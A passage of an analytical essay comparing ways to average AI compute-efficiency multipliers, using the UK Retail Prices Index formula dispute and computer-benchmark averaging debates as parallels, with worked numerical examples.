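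### Why the gap grows with dispersion

The gap between the formulas depends on how much the price relatives vary. Diewert shows that when the relatives are close together, the Carli index exceeds the Jevons index by roughly half the variance of their proportional deviations from their mean. The harmonic mean is below the Jevons index by about the same amount.

The bell-curve formula for AM / HM has an exact counterpart for this gap. If the logarithms of the relatives follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the geometric mean is e^μ and the arithmetic mean is e^(μ + s²/2). The arithmetic mean is higher because a relative that is one step above the middle on the logarithmic scale adds more to the total than a relative one step below takes away. Dividing one by the other gives

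AM / GM = e^(s²/2).

| s | Arithmetic mean divided by geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.65 |
| 2.36 | 16 |

At s = 0.1, most items' price changes are within about 10% of the geometric mean, and the choice of formula changes the index by only 0.5%. The last row uses the spread of MIRI's twelve yearly rates of progress. The actual ratio for those rates is 83 rather than 16, because one rate of nearly 30,000 is much further from the rest than expected under a bell curve. Diewert's approximation doesn't work for these rates because it would make the geometric mean negative.

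The gap that price statisticians have been arguing about is therefore much smaller than the gap between averages of compute multipliers. A fraction of a percentage point a year still adds up to a lot of money when pensions and government bonds depend on the price index.

### The Retail Prices Index

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) began in 1956. Employers, landlords and governments came to use it for wages, pensions, rail fares, contracts and bonds. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Elementary aggregate formula*, in 2012 the RPI used Carli for 27% of the index and Dutot for 29%, with weighted formulas for almost all the rest. The newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI) used Jevons for 63%, Dutot for 5% and Carli for none.

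The CPI follows a European regulation of 1996. Countries that wanted to join the euro had to keep their inflation close to that of the three members with the lowest rates, so the European Union needed comparable figures. The regulation barred Carli unless a country could show that Carli's results differed from those of the permitted formulas by no more than 0.1 percentage points a year on average.

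Changing the formula lowered measured inflation by 0.65 points in Britain, but by no more than 0.1 points in five of the seven countries with estimates. Courtney explains that a French price collector would look for a shirt of a tightly specified material, colour and quality, while a British one would pick whatever shirt the shop typically sold. So the British sample included both designer and cheap shirts, and their prices moved less closely together.

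The formula effect is the part of the gap between the RPI and the CPI that comes from their different formulas. Levell puts it at 0.5 percentage points a year from 2005 to 2009 and 0.9 points from 2010. In 2018, ONS put its recent average at 0.7 points.

The jump in 2010 was an accident, as Leyland (2024) explains in *Elementary Index Formulae*. Shops tend to discount garments before replacing them with new ones at full price. Price collectors often treated the two prices as equivalent, so the index recorded the discount but not the return to full price, and clothing seemed to get ever cheaper. To correct this, the ONS changed its rules for collecting clothing prices. One change let collectors choose items that were on sale in January, the base month for the rest of the year's comparisons. The share of sale prices in the January sample rose from about 12% to 22% by 2011.

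A garment discounted in January has a very high price relative once the sale ends. In one of Leyland's examples, one of four prices rises from £1 to £6 while the others hardly change, which gives a Carli index of 2.3, a Jevons index of 1.6 and a Dutot index of 1.3. The ONS had not tested the new rules beforehand because it considered them too minor. By 2012 the formula effect for clothing alone averaged 6 points, which is roughly what the formula above gives for s = 0.34.

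ONS regards clothing as the clearest evidence against Carli. It compared the change in each item's typical price between January 2010 and January 2018 with the item's index. For about 20 items, the Carli index at least doubled although the typical price rose by no more than about 50%. The Jevons indexes stayed fairly close to the typical prices.

In 2012 the ONS commissioned a report from Erwin Diewert, who has written much of the modern theory of price indexes. His report, *Consumer Price Statistics in the UK*, recommended that the RPI replace Carli with either Jevons or the Carruthers-Sellwood-Ward-Dalén index. The ONS then held a public consultation. More than 400 people responded, and the great majority wanted no change to the RPI.

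As a result of the dispute, the ONS began publishing a second index in March 2013, RPIJ, which was the RPI with Jevons in place of Carli. Levell reports that RPI inflation averaged 2.9% a year from 1998 to 2013, and that RPIJ would have given 2.5%. The RPI kept Carli and lost its status as a National Statistic. The ONS says the RPI lost that status because its methods did not meet international standards and because the decision to freeze them ruled out improvement.

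A promise to investors has delayed any further change. Leyland explains in *The Retail Prices Index, Student Loans and the future of household measures* that the government began selling bonds linked to the RPI in 1981 and promised buyers early repayment if a fundamental change to the index seriously harmed their interests. The last bond with this clause matures in 2030. From then on, the ONS will calculate the RPI in the same way as CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs, and the RPI will no longer use Carli.

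### The defence of Carli

Courtney gives the fullest defence of Carli and believes that most of the gap comes from the CPI understating inflation. Levell prefers Jevons but accepts some of the opposing arguments.

The defenders' simplest point is that the bounce example does not describe the RPI. Within each year, the RPI compares every price directly with its January level, so a price that returns to that level has a relative of exactly 1. The ONS chains the results only once a year, after combining the items into larger groups. Leyland calls the belief that a Carli index must rise when prices return to their earlier level one of the biggest myths about its use in Britain.

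Courtney cites Gareth Jones's estimate of how much bouncing matters in practice. Bouncing between the yearly links cannot affect January, the month of the link, so Jones compared the formula effect in January with that in other months and found a difference of only 0.02 percentage points over fifteen years. But an ONS study of chaining over three months in 2009 and 2010 found more drift with Carli than with Jevons or Dutot in most classes of goods. Courtney replies that the study chained monthly, and that most of the drift was in food and drink, for which the RPI uses Dutot. On this evidence, drift accounts for little of the formula effect, and most of it is the gap between an arithmetic and a geometric mean of varied price changes.

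Levell's new test revises a related one that Dalén proposed in 1992, which requires that an index not change if shops merely swap prices with one another. Critics, including Diewert, replied that the same loaf in a different shop is a different product, so a swap is a real change. To answer this criticism, Levell has the shops swap prices and then swap back. If one shop goes from £1 to £1.25 and back while another does the reverse, the chained Carli index rises by 5.06%, while the Jevons and Dutot indexes do not change. Courtney considers the extra test unnecessary because it is another case of bouncing prices. The test also requires chaining, so the direct Carli index used in the RPI does not fail it within any one year.

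#### What the index should estimate

The stronger defence of Carli is statistical. Most agencies combine their elementary indexes with a Laspeyres-type formula, which measures the cost of buying the old basket of goods at the new prices. This equals an arithmetic mean of price relatives, weighted by each item's share of old spending. If the shares are equal, or the agency samples items in proportion to spending, Carli is an unbiased estimate of the Laspeyres index. Jevons is then too low on average, because a geometric mean is never above an arithmetic one.

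Diewert's case for Jevons starts from a different model, in which the logarithms of the price relatives vary randomly around a common trend. The average logarithm estimates the trend, and converting it back into a ratio gives the Jevons index. Levell points out that the model may well describe how prices move, but it does not determine which average people want to know. If they want the arithmetic mean, Jevons underestimates it even when the model is true.

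An unbiased formula can still have larger errors than a biased one, because its results may vary more from sample to sample. An ONS team tested this by drawing repeated samples from records of alcohol purchases from 2003 to 2011 and comparing each formula with the Laspeyres index for the full data. Carli was too low by 1.2% on average and Jevons by 1.9%, and Carli had the smaller typical error with samples of more than four prices. When the team compared them with a Fisher index, which gives equal importance to the old and new baskets, Carli was 0.33% too high and Jevons 0.38% too low, so the two differed from it by similar amounts.

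Levell repeated the exercise with purchases from January to October 2010, drawing 30,000 samples for each comparison. The target was again the average price change weighted by old spending. For alcohol, Jevons had the smaller error in every month, the opposite of the ONS team's result. For bread, the better formula depended on the month, the sample size and the base month, so these studies do not support a general rule for choosing between the formulas.

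#### What shoppers do

Another argument for the geometric mean is that it better reflects shoppers' switching to whatever has become relatively cheaper. US officials said this when the country adopted the geometric mean for much of its index in 1999. Diewert rejects the argument because an agency without data on quantities cannot know how much people switch.

Levell thinks economics can still help. If the aim is to measure how much more a household must spend to stay equally well off, the right index depends on how people respond to price changes. It is of the Laspeyres type if they never switch between items, and a weighted geometric mean if they keep the share of their budget spent on each item constant. To choose without data, Levell uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the assumption that adds the least information. With nothing known about the items, this means assuming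 that each item has an equal share of spending in both periods. The shares are then constant, so the index is Jevons. Levell would still allow Carli where switching is unlikely, as with medicines.

Equal shares are assumed for lack of data about shoppers, so better data could overturn the assumption. Courtney argues that the data often contradict it, because prices also change in response to demand. When an item becomes fashionable, its price and sales rise together. In that case both formulas give a lower result than a Fisher index, and Jevons is further below it. ONS research on clothing found no evidence that shoppers switched between brands as prices changed.

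#### The advisory panel

*The use of unweighted indices in ONS's consumer price statistics* (2019), which the ONS wrote for its Advisory Panel on Consumer Prices, lists five main points that witnesses to a parliamentary inquiry had made in favour of Carli. The replies below come from the same paper, except for Levell's.

| Point in favour of Carli | Reply |
|---|---|
| All unweighted formulas have faults, and critics exaggerate Carli's | ONS: they all have faults, but Carli's are more serious |
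| A study of clothing prices gathered from websites shows that Jevons is too low | ONS: the study shows only that it is hard to build an index from such data |
| The ONS could drop clothing from the RPI, use another formula for it or collect its prices differently | ONS: a trial made the formula effect very slightly worse, and big changes in collection could damage the CPI |
| Only Carli gives an unbiased estimate of a Laspeyres index | Levell: this depends on how the agency samples, and a biased formula can have smaller errors |
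| Chain drift adds less than 0.02 points a year | Johnson review of 2015: drift is a serious problem because of chaining at higher levels |

The panel had already discussed Courtney's paper in 2016. The panel found the mathematical arguments finely balanced and decided against Carli because of the clothing evidence. That evidence concerns one formula applied to one kind of data, so it does not show that an arithmetic mean of price relatives is always wrong.

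Leyland's paper, a draft posted on the panel's website in January 2025, comes closer to this view. It is one member's contribution, not a finding of the panel. Leyland argues that each formula can give absurd results on the wrong data, and that statisticians should look at the data before choosing one. In an example unfavourable to Jevons, three prices rise and a fourth falls from £4.50 to £0.50. The Jevons index is 0.68, a fall of about a third, while Carli gives 0.97 and Dutot 1.01. Leyland advises looking for suspiciously low price relatives when using Jevons and suspiciously high ones when using Carli.

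For compute, the suspicious values are mostly low, because a new method can cut the compute needed for a skill a thousandfold but rarely raises it that much. A Carli index of compute requirements, which corresponds to the harmonic mean of the multipliers, is therefore safe from the kind of outlier that distorted the RPI's clothing figures, but the arithmetic mean of the multipliers is not.

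## The case for the geometric mean

Computer scientists have their own version of the Carli dispute. To compare machines, they time each one on a set of test programs, or benchmarks, divide each running time by a reference machine's time on the same program, and average the ratios. SPEC, a widely used set of benchmarks, uses the geometric mean.

Supporters of the geometric mean argue that a ranking should not depend on the choice of reference and that successive gains should multiply together correctly. Both arguments also apply to compute multipliers. A third argument, specific to AI, is based on how test scores rise with training compute.

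### Rankings that depend on the reference

*Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a textbook, gives an example in which computer B takes ten times as long as computer A on one program and a tenth as long on another. B's times relative to A's are 10 and 0.1, with an arithmetic mean of 5.05, so A looks about five times as fast. A's times relative to B's are 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so with B as the reference, B looks about five times as fast.

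Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, showed that this can upset the ranking of real machines. They used the running times of three processors, R, M and Z, on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 417 | 244 | 134 |
| F | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| H | 66 | 153 | 135 |
| I | 39,449 | 33,527 | 66,000 |
| K | 772 | 368 | 369 |

With R as the reference, M's relative times are 0.59, 0.84, 2.32, 0.85 and 0.48. Their arithmetic mean is 1.01, so M looks slightly slower than R. The next table repeats the calculation for every machine and every reference, with lower values meaning faster machines.

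| Reference | Arithmetic: R | M | Z | Geometric: R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| M | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Z | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic mean ranks each processor fastest when it is the reference, and the harmonic mean ranks it slowest. The geometric mean always gives the order Z, M, R, and the ratio between any two processors stays the same apart from rounding. The geometric mean of Z's times relative to R is the geometric mean of Z's raw times divided by that of R's, so a shared reference cancels from the ratio between two processors.

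For compute multipliers, the reference is the old method. Suppose two laboratories want to know whether new method P or new method Q is better. P needs 1 unit of compute for arithmetic and 100 for translation, and Q needs 10 for each. The first laboratory's old method needs 100 units for each skill. The second laboratory's old method needs 10 for arithmetic and 1,000 for translation.

| | Multipliers of P | Multipliers of Q | Arithmetic means | Geometric means |
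|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 100 and 1 | 10 and 10 | P 50.5, Q 10 | P 10, Q 10 |
| Second laboratory | 10 and 10 | 1 and 100 | P 10, Q 50.5 | P 10, Q 10 |

The laboratories agree on every measurement of P and Q, but they choose different methods if they use the arithmetic mean. They also disagree if they use the harmonic mean, which ranks Q ahead at the first laboratory and P ahead at the second.

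### Why only the geometric mean is consistent

The geometric mean is the only average with this kind of consistency. Suppose a rule turns n multipliers into a single figure and meets three conditions:

1. If every multiplier is x, the figure is x.
2. The order of the skills makes no difference.
3. If a laboratory adopts one method and then another, so that each skill's multipliers multiply together, the combined figure is the product of the two methods' figures.

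The third condition makes the logarithm of the figure a sum of separate terms, one for each skill. The second makes every term the same function of its skill's multiplier. When all n multipliers equal x, the first condition requires the n equal terms to add up to log x, so each is (log x)/n. The sum is therefore the average of the multipliers' logarithms, and the figure is their geometric mean.

Fleming and Wallace gave a proof of this kind. Ertel (1994), in *On the definition of speedup*, gave another for parallel algorithms, which split a task between processors. These algorithms' running times can vary randomly, and the usual measure of speedup divides one average time by another. Ertel wanted a measure that also showed how much the speedup fluctuates, so he averaged the ratios themselves. He proved that only the geometric mean satisfies a set of intuitive axioms for such an average.

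A critic of the geometric mean has to reject one of the conditions, and the third is the natural target. It holds automatically for a single skill measured at a fixed score. Requiring it of the average is a choice, and it has consequences for how much a concentrated gain is worth. Compare a method that doubles the efficiency of one skill twice with a method that doubles the efficiency of two skills once:

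| Multipliers | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes how, in computer benchmarks, the arithmetic mean amplifies repeated gains on the same program, the harmonic mean diminishes them, and the geometric mean treats them like gains on different programs.

Nematallah's rule for choosing between the means depends on how people value changes in the quantity they want to improve, such as running time. If equal percentage changes matter equally, the geometric mean is the right choice. If equal absolute changes matter equally, the right choice is the arithmetic mean when the measured number rises with that quantity, and the harmonic mean when it falls as that quantity rises.

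By this rule, SPEC is right to use the geometric mean. One of its benchmarks takes 503 seconds on a particular server and another takes 113, but the first is not 4.5 times as important, so a 10% improvement should count the same on either. SPEC also assumes that its ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which Nematallah considers irrelevant for comparing two machines. The distribution matters for other tasks, such as estimating a typical value from repeated measurements of the same thing.

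The corresponding assumption for AI is that a skill is not 100 times as important merely because it takes 100 times as much compute to learn. That seems reasonable for a general measure of progress, but it is less reasonable for someone who has to pay for all the compute. Z comes first in Fleming and Wallace's ranking by geometric mean but takes almost twice as long as M to run all five benchmarks, which is why critics say the geometric mean matches no actual workload.

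*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) gives a related example in which the speedups of a modified system average 2.6, while their geometric mean puts it level with the original. It recommends the geometric mean for comparing the time each benchmark takes, but warns that in general this mean "has no simple interpretation". Consistency alone does not answer that objection, because a rule can give the same ranking whichever reference is used and still rank by something nobody cares about.

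### Gains that compound

Forecasters often multiply yearly gains together, so an average that doesn't compound to the correct total will mislead them. Suppose a farm grows equal amounts of apples, oranges and pears. The apple harvest rises tenfold in the first year, the orange harvest in the second and the pear harvest in the third, with no other changes. After three years, the farm grows ten times as much of every fruit.

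Each year's multipliers are 10, 1 and 1 in some order. Multiplying the yearly means together gives:

| Mean | One year | Three years multiplied together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 64 |
| Geometric | 2.15 | 10 |
| Harmonic | 1.43 | 2.9 |

Only the geometric mean gives the correct answer of 10. The errors in the other two are a form of chain drift. Someone who reported only the most improved fruit each year would do even worse and conclude that fruit production had risen a thousandfold.

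The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a new method cuts the compute needed for arithmetic tenfold, next year's does the same for translation, and the following year's does the same for coding, developers can truthfully announce a tenfold gain each year. Multiplying the three gains would suggest a thousandfold improvement, but the resulting model would not be a thousand times as efficient at any task.

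This argument favours the geometric mean over the arithmetic and harmonic means, but not over every other formula. For example, the farm's total harvest rises by factors of 4, 1.75 and 1.43, which also multiply to 10. These factors compound correctly because each one is calculated from the quantities at the end of the previous year.

#### When the list of skills changes

The geometric mean compounds correctly only if the list of skills stays the same. Suppose the statistician drops each fruit after its harvest has risen and adds one whose harvest has not. The list is apples and oranges in the first year, oranges and pears in the second, and pears and plums in the third. Each year, the harvest of the first fruit listed rises tenfold and the other does not change, so the yearly geometric mean is √10, or about 3.16. Over three years that compounds to about 32. But over the whole period, three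 of the four harvests rose tenfold and the plum harvest did not change, so the geometric mean is about 5.6.

Lists of benchmarks change often in AI because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, benchmarks saturate quickly. Once most models score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer measure progress, and researchers turn to a harder one. If they add each benchmark just before its period of fastest improvement and drop it just after, the compounded figure will be too high whichever mean they use.

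Some gains also stop being useful. A method for cleaning training data might help a small model and do nothing for the much larger models trained three years later. A long-run comparison should leave out its multiplier, but a product of yearly figures will still include it. The safest check is to compare the newest method directly with the oldest on the same list of skills.

#### When improvements overlap

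Compounding can also fail for a single measure of performance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small language models. They replaced a modern transformer's improvements with older alternatives one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They also built a "retro" transformer with four of the improvements reversed together: the activation function, the normalisation, the method of encoding word positions and the learning-rate schedule.

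| Comparison | Product of the separate gains | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another. They give the analogy of a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run far worse than the original Model T did. Testing the engine this way would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

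These results are evidence against multiplying separate gains, whichever mean produced them. They do not contradict the third condition in the proof, which concerns methods adopted in sequence. If the LSTM needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss of 5.3, the next method 20 and the one after that 10, the multipliers are 5 and 2, and their product is the overall gain of 10. The middle method's 20 units are the denominator of the first multiplier (100/20) and the numerator of the second (20/10), so they cancel. The rule fails when researchers measure every gain against the same modern model and then multiply the gains as if the methods had been measured in sequence.

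### Scores that rise with the logarithm of compute

The geometric mean has a simple interpretation if test scores rise by a fixed number of points each time compute rises tenfold, which answers the complaint that it has none. Davidson and colleagues made that assumption for some of their extrapolations. The following derivation uses it too, but is new.

Suppose the old method's score on skill i is

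sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ log₁₀ C,

where C is training compute and bᵢ is the slope, the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. A new method with a multiplier of mᵢ scores as much as the old method would with mᵢ times the compute, so it adds

gᵢ = bᵢ log₁₀ mᵢ

points. The question is how much extra compute, spread over the whole model, would have raised the old method's average score by the same amount. Call this uniform increase k. It adds bᵢ log₁₀ k points to skill i, so k must satisfy

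(b₁ + … + bₙ) log₁₀ k = b₁ log₁₀ m₁ + … + bₙ log₁₀ mₙ.

If the slopes are equal, they cancel. The logarithm of k is then the average of the multipliers' logarithms, so k is their geometric mean. The geometric mean is therefore the increase in compute that would have given the same average score, which is very close to what people mean by effective compute.

If the slopes differ, k is a weighted geometric mean in which each skill's weight is its share of the total slope. Since bᵢ log₁₀ mᵢ is just the gain in points, the formula simplifies to

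log₁₀ k = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ).

#### An example with unequal slopes

Suppose a new method adds 10 points to each of two skills. A tenfold increase in compute would have added 20 points to the first and 2 to the second. The multipliers are 10^(10/20), or 3.2, and 10^(10/2), or 100,000. Their unweighted geometric mean is 562, and their slope-weighted geometric mean is 10^(20/22), or 8.1.

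The old method's scores show which of the two is right:

| | First skill | Second skill | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Old method with 8.1 times the compute | 18.2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Old method with 562 times the compute | 55 | 5.5 | 30 |

The plain geometric mean overstates the average gain threefold. It gives equal weight to the second skill's multiplier of 100,000, which is so large mainly because extra compute does little for that skill. Even the correct figure of 8.1 doesn't show that the new method improves the two skills equally, while extra compute would mostly improve the first.

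Slopes on real benchmarks can be much closer together. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain found that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, at least above 10²⁴ operations. Scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, rise by about 17 points, though the trend is noisier. A method that added 10 points to both would have multipliers of 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 3.9 on MATH Level 5. Their plain geometric mean is 5.1 and their slope-weighted mean is 4.9, so the weights hardly matter here.

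#### The units of the scores

Slope weighting has its own weakness, because it treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another even though the size of a point depends on the marking scale. Suppose examiners mark the first test in the example out of 10 instead of 100. Its slope falls from 20 to 2 and its gain from 10 points to 1. Its multiplier is still 3.2, but the weighted mean becomes 10^(11/4), or about 562.

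That is the plain geometric mean again, because both slopes are now 2. The plain version is correct for anyone who measures each skill on a scale where a tenfold increase in compute is worth the same number of points. It also avoids the units problem of the Dutot price index. Someone who thinks a gain of ten percentage points matters equally on both tests should use the slope weights instead. The choice depends on which gains count as equal, which can't be determined from the multipliers alone.

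#### When the line is not straight

The derivation also requires the line to be straight over the multipliers' whole range. On GPQA Diamond, Denain found that most models below 10²⁴ operations do little better than guess, so the slope there is close to zero. At the other end, no score can rise above 100%. A multiplier of 100,000 requires a straight line across five orders of magnitude of compute, and few benchmarks are likely to have one.

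Loss follows a different curve, because its distance from the floor shrinks as a power of compute. For a modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found that this distance falls in proportion to C^−0.093. Suppose that two skills follow this curve from the same starting point and that a new method has multipliers of 100 and 1. The uniform increase in compute that would give the same average loss is

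((100^−0.093 + 1) / 2)^(−1/0.093),

or about 7.8. The geometric mean is 10, while the arithmetic mean is 50.5 and the harmonic mean 1.98. The smaller the exponent, the closer the answer is to 10. So the geometric mean is a good approximation when performance improves slowly with compute, even if it does not improve in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Multipliers that change with scale

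The arguments from consistency assume that a method has one multiplier for each skill, and that reversing the comparison gives the reciprocal of that multiplier. Neither assumption holds if the multiplier changes with the amount of compute.

The transformer's gain over the LSTM is the best-documented example. According to Epoch AI's account of the original results from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, raises the gain at the smaller scale to 7.9. The transformer's loss falls faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. Given these exponents, the multiplier should grow by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

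Suppose a researcher compares the two methods at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A transformer trained with that much compute matches an LSTM trained with 26 times as much. But a transformer can match an LSTM trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ operations at a smaller scale, where the transformer's advantage is also smaller. Interpolating between the two measurements suggests that the transformer would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, a tenth as much. The multiplier is 26 in one direction and 1/10 in the other, so their product is 2.6 instead of 1. The geometric mean cannot correct this, because the two directions start from different measurements.

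Researchers can restore reversibility by fixing the level of performance instead of the budget. Each method needs a certain amount of compute to reach a given loss, so reversing the comparison inverts the ratio. With several skills, they would choose a score for each skill and find the compute each method needs to reach it. The geometric mean of these multipliers passes the time reversal test. However, the new method may need 10²⁰ operations to reach the chosen score on one skill and 10²⁴ on another, so the average no longer describes any single model. A laboratory that wants to know the effective compute of a model it has trained must fix the budget, and then its multipliers may not be reversible.

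Scale can also change the ranking of methods. Forethought discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. One study estimates their gain over ordinary transformers as a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and another estimates a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. The gain from filtering training data may shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small budgets, but with enough compute it is best not to filter.

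The geometric mean has one advantage here. Suppose a method's multiplier for arithmetic is 10 at 10²⁰ operations and grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, while its multiplier for translation is always 1.

| Mean | At 10²⁰ operations | At 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.5 | 400 |
| Geometric | 3.2 | 28 |
| Harmonic | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If each skill's multiplier follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, so does their geometric mean, and its slope is the average of the two skills' slopes. A researcher who knows the geometric mean at two scales can therefore extrapolate it to others. At large scales, by contrast, the arithmetic mean grows almost as fast as the multiplier for arithmetic, and the harmonic mean hardly grows at all.

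That condition is hard to check at the scale of current models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements they studied had made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the compute budgets of 2023. They then raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74, before any averaging across skills.

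## The case for the harmonic mean and the ratio of totals

People who pay for training compute mostly want to know how much of it a new method saves. On this view, an average of multipliers should be the factor by which a laboratory's total compute use would fall if it repeated a specified body of work with the new method.

### Repeating the same work

Suppose the old method used cᵢ units of compute on skill i. If the gain is the same at every scale, the new method reaches the same score with cᵢ/mᵢ. The total therefore falls by a factor of

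(c₁ + … + cₙ) / (c₁/m₁ + … + cₙ/mₙ).

If every skill takes the same amount of compute c, the numerator of the ratio of totals is nc and the denominator is c(1/m₁ + … + 1/mₙ). The c cancels and leaves n / (1/m₁ + … + 1/mₙ), which is the harmonic mean of the multipliers.

If two skills have multipliers of 100 and 1, and each originally took 50 units of compute, the old total is 100 units and the new total is 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 units, a 1.98-fold saving. A laboratory that relied on the geometric mean of 10 would budget only 10 units, though the second skill alone needs 50.

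*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores AI coding agents on this principle. Each agent has eight hours per task to speed up 32 scientific programs. Its score is the share of the original running time it saves, averaged over the programs with equal weight. An average saving of s corresponds to a harmonic mean speedup of 1/(1 − s), which is also the overall speedup if the programs originally took equally long. The harmonic column below is calculated from the published savings with this formula.

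| Agent | Average saving | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74 | 2.47 |

Sonnet saves more time, but Opus has the higher geometric mean. The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus's runs, which count as no speedup, and programs with no speedup lower the harmonic mean the most. On the other 29 programs, Opus saved 65.6%. Kimi K3 is third of the 16 agents by geometric mean and seventh by time saved. Each agent ran only once per task, so small differences between agents are unreliable, but the two columns rank the agents differently on the same runs.

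### Smith's three computers

Computer scientists debated this question long before AI agents existed. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) starts from the premise that the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it needs for a specified amount of computation. In Smith's example, three computers run two programs, each performing 100 million arithmetic operations. The speeds are in millions of operations per second.

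| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes both programs in 1/25 of the time Computer 1 takes, yet by the arithmetic mean Computer 1 appears ten times as fast as Computer 3. The geometric mean is the same for Computers 1 and 2, although Computer 2 finishes in a ninth of the time. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, because it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time. Smith points out that everyone calculates the speed of a single program this way, and sees no reason to calculate it differently for two.

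Smith, responding to Fleming and Wallace, concedes that their geometric mean gives the same ranking whatever the reference machine, but calls it "consistently wrong". In one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples, a processor takes 10 units of time on one program and 80 on another. With the programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4, it is the slowest of three processors by total time but the fastest by geometric mean.

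Smith averaged speeds, not speedups, and the difference matters for compute multipliers. Relative to Computer 1, Computer 3 has speedups of 0.05 on Program 1 and 50 on Program 2. Their unweighted harmonic mean is about 0.1, which would make Computer 3 about ten times slower than Computer 1. This is correct for a workload that splits its time on Computer 1 equally between the two programs, but that workload runs Program 1 a thousand times for each run of Program 2. To find the total time for one run of each program, an analyst needs the times on Computer 1 as well as the speedups.

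### The ratio of totals

Let wᵢ be skill i's share of the old compute. The total old compute divided by the total new compute is then

1 / (w₁/m₁ + … + wₙ/mₙ),

a harmonic mean weighted by old cost. It is also the reciprocal of the Dutot index, with compute costs in place of prices. For Computer 3, the weights are 1/1,001 and 1,000/1,001, and the formula gives the correct speedup of 25.

In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, John proves the same identity for computer programs and gives an example with five of them. Their speedups are 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25, which have an arithmetic mean of 1.81, a geometric mean of 1.52 and a harmonic mean of 1.32. The total time falls only from 2,000 seconds to 1,800, a speedup of 1.11, because the program that slowed down originally took half of the total time.

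A single skill that takes a lot of compute can also reverse the choice between two methods. Suppose a laboratory used 900 units of compute on coding, 50 on arithmetic and 50 on translation.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for coding | 1.25 | 10 |
| Multiplier for arithmetic | 1,000 | 1 |
| Multiplier for translation | 10 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 337 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 23 | 2.2 |
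| Harmonic mean | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Ratio of totals | 1.4 | 5.3 |

All three plain means favour method A, although the laboratory would need 725 units with method A and 190 with method B. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) also rejects all three plain means. It rejects the arithmetic and harmonic means because a gain on a program that runs for three days should not count the same as a gain on one that runs for three seconds, and the geometric mean because the speedups belong to different programs and are not successive speedups of the same one.

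The ratio of totals also gives the same ranking whichever old method is used, because the old total cancels when an analyst compares two new methods. The two laboratories that disagreed about methods P and Q would both choose Q, which needs only 20 units of compute in total while P needs 101, although the geometric mean makes the methods equal. This does not contradict the proof that only the geometric mean is consistent, because the proof covers only rules that use the multipliers alone. Smith's advice to add up the raw amounts before comparing with a reference follows from the same point.

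The drawback is that the ratio of totals shares the Dutot formula's problem with units. Just as a statistician has to choose whether to count gloves singly or in pairs, a researcher has to choose a target score for each skill. Halving a model's distance from its lowest possible loss can take about 90 times the compute, so making the translation target that much stricter would raise the compute translation originally needed from 50 units to 4,500. Translation would then determine the result instead of coding, and method A would beat method B.

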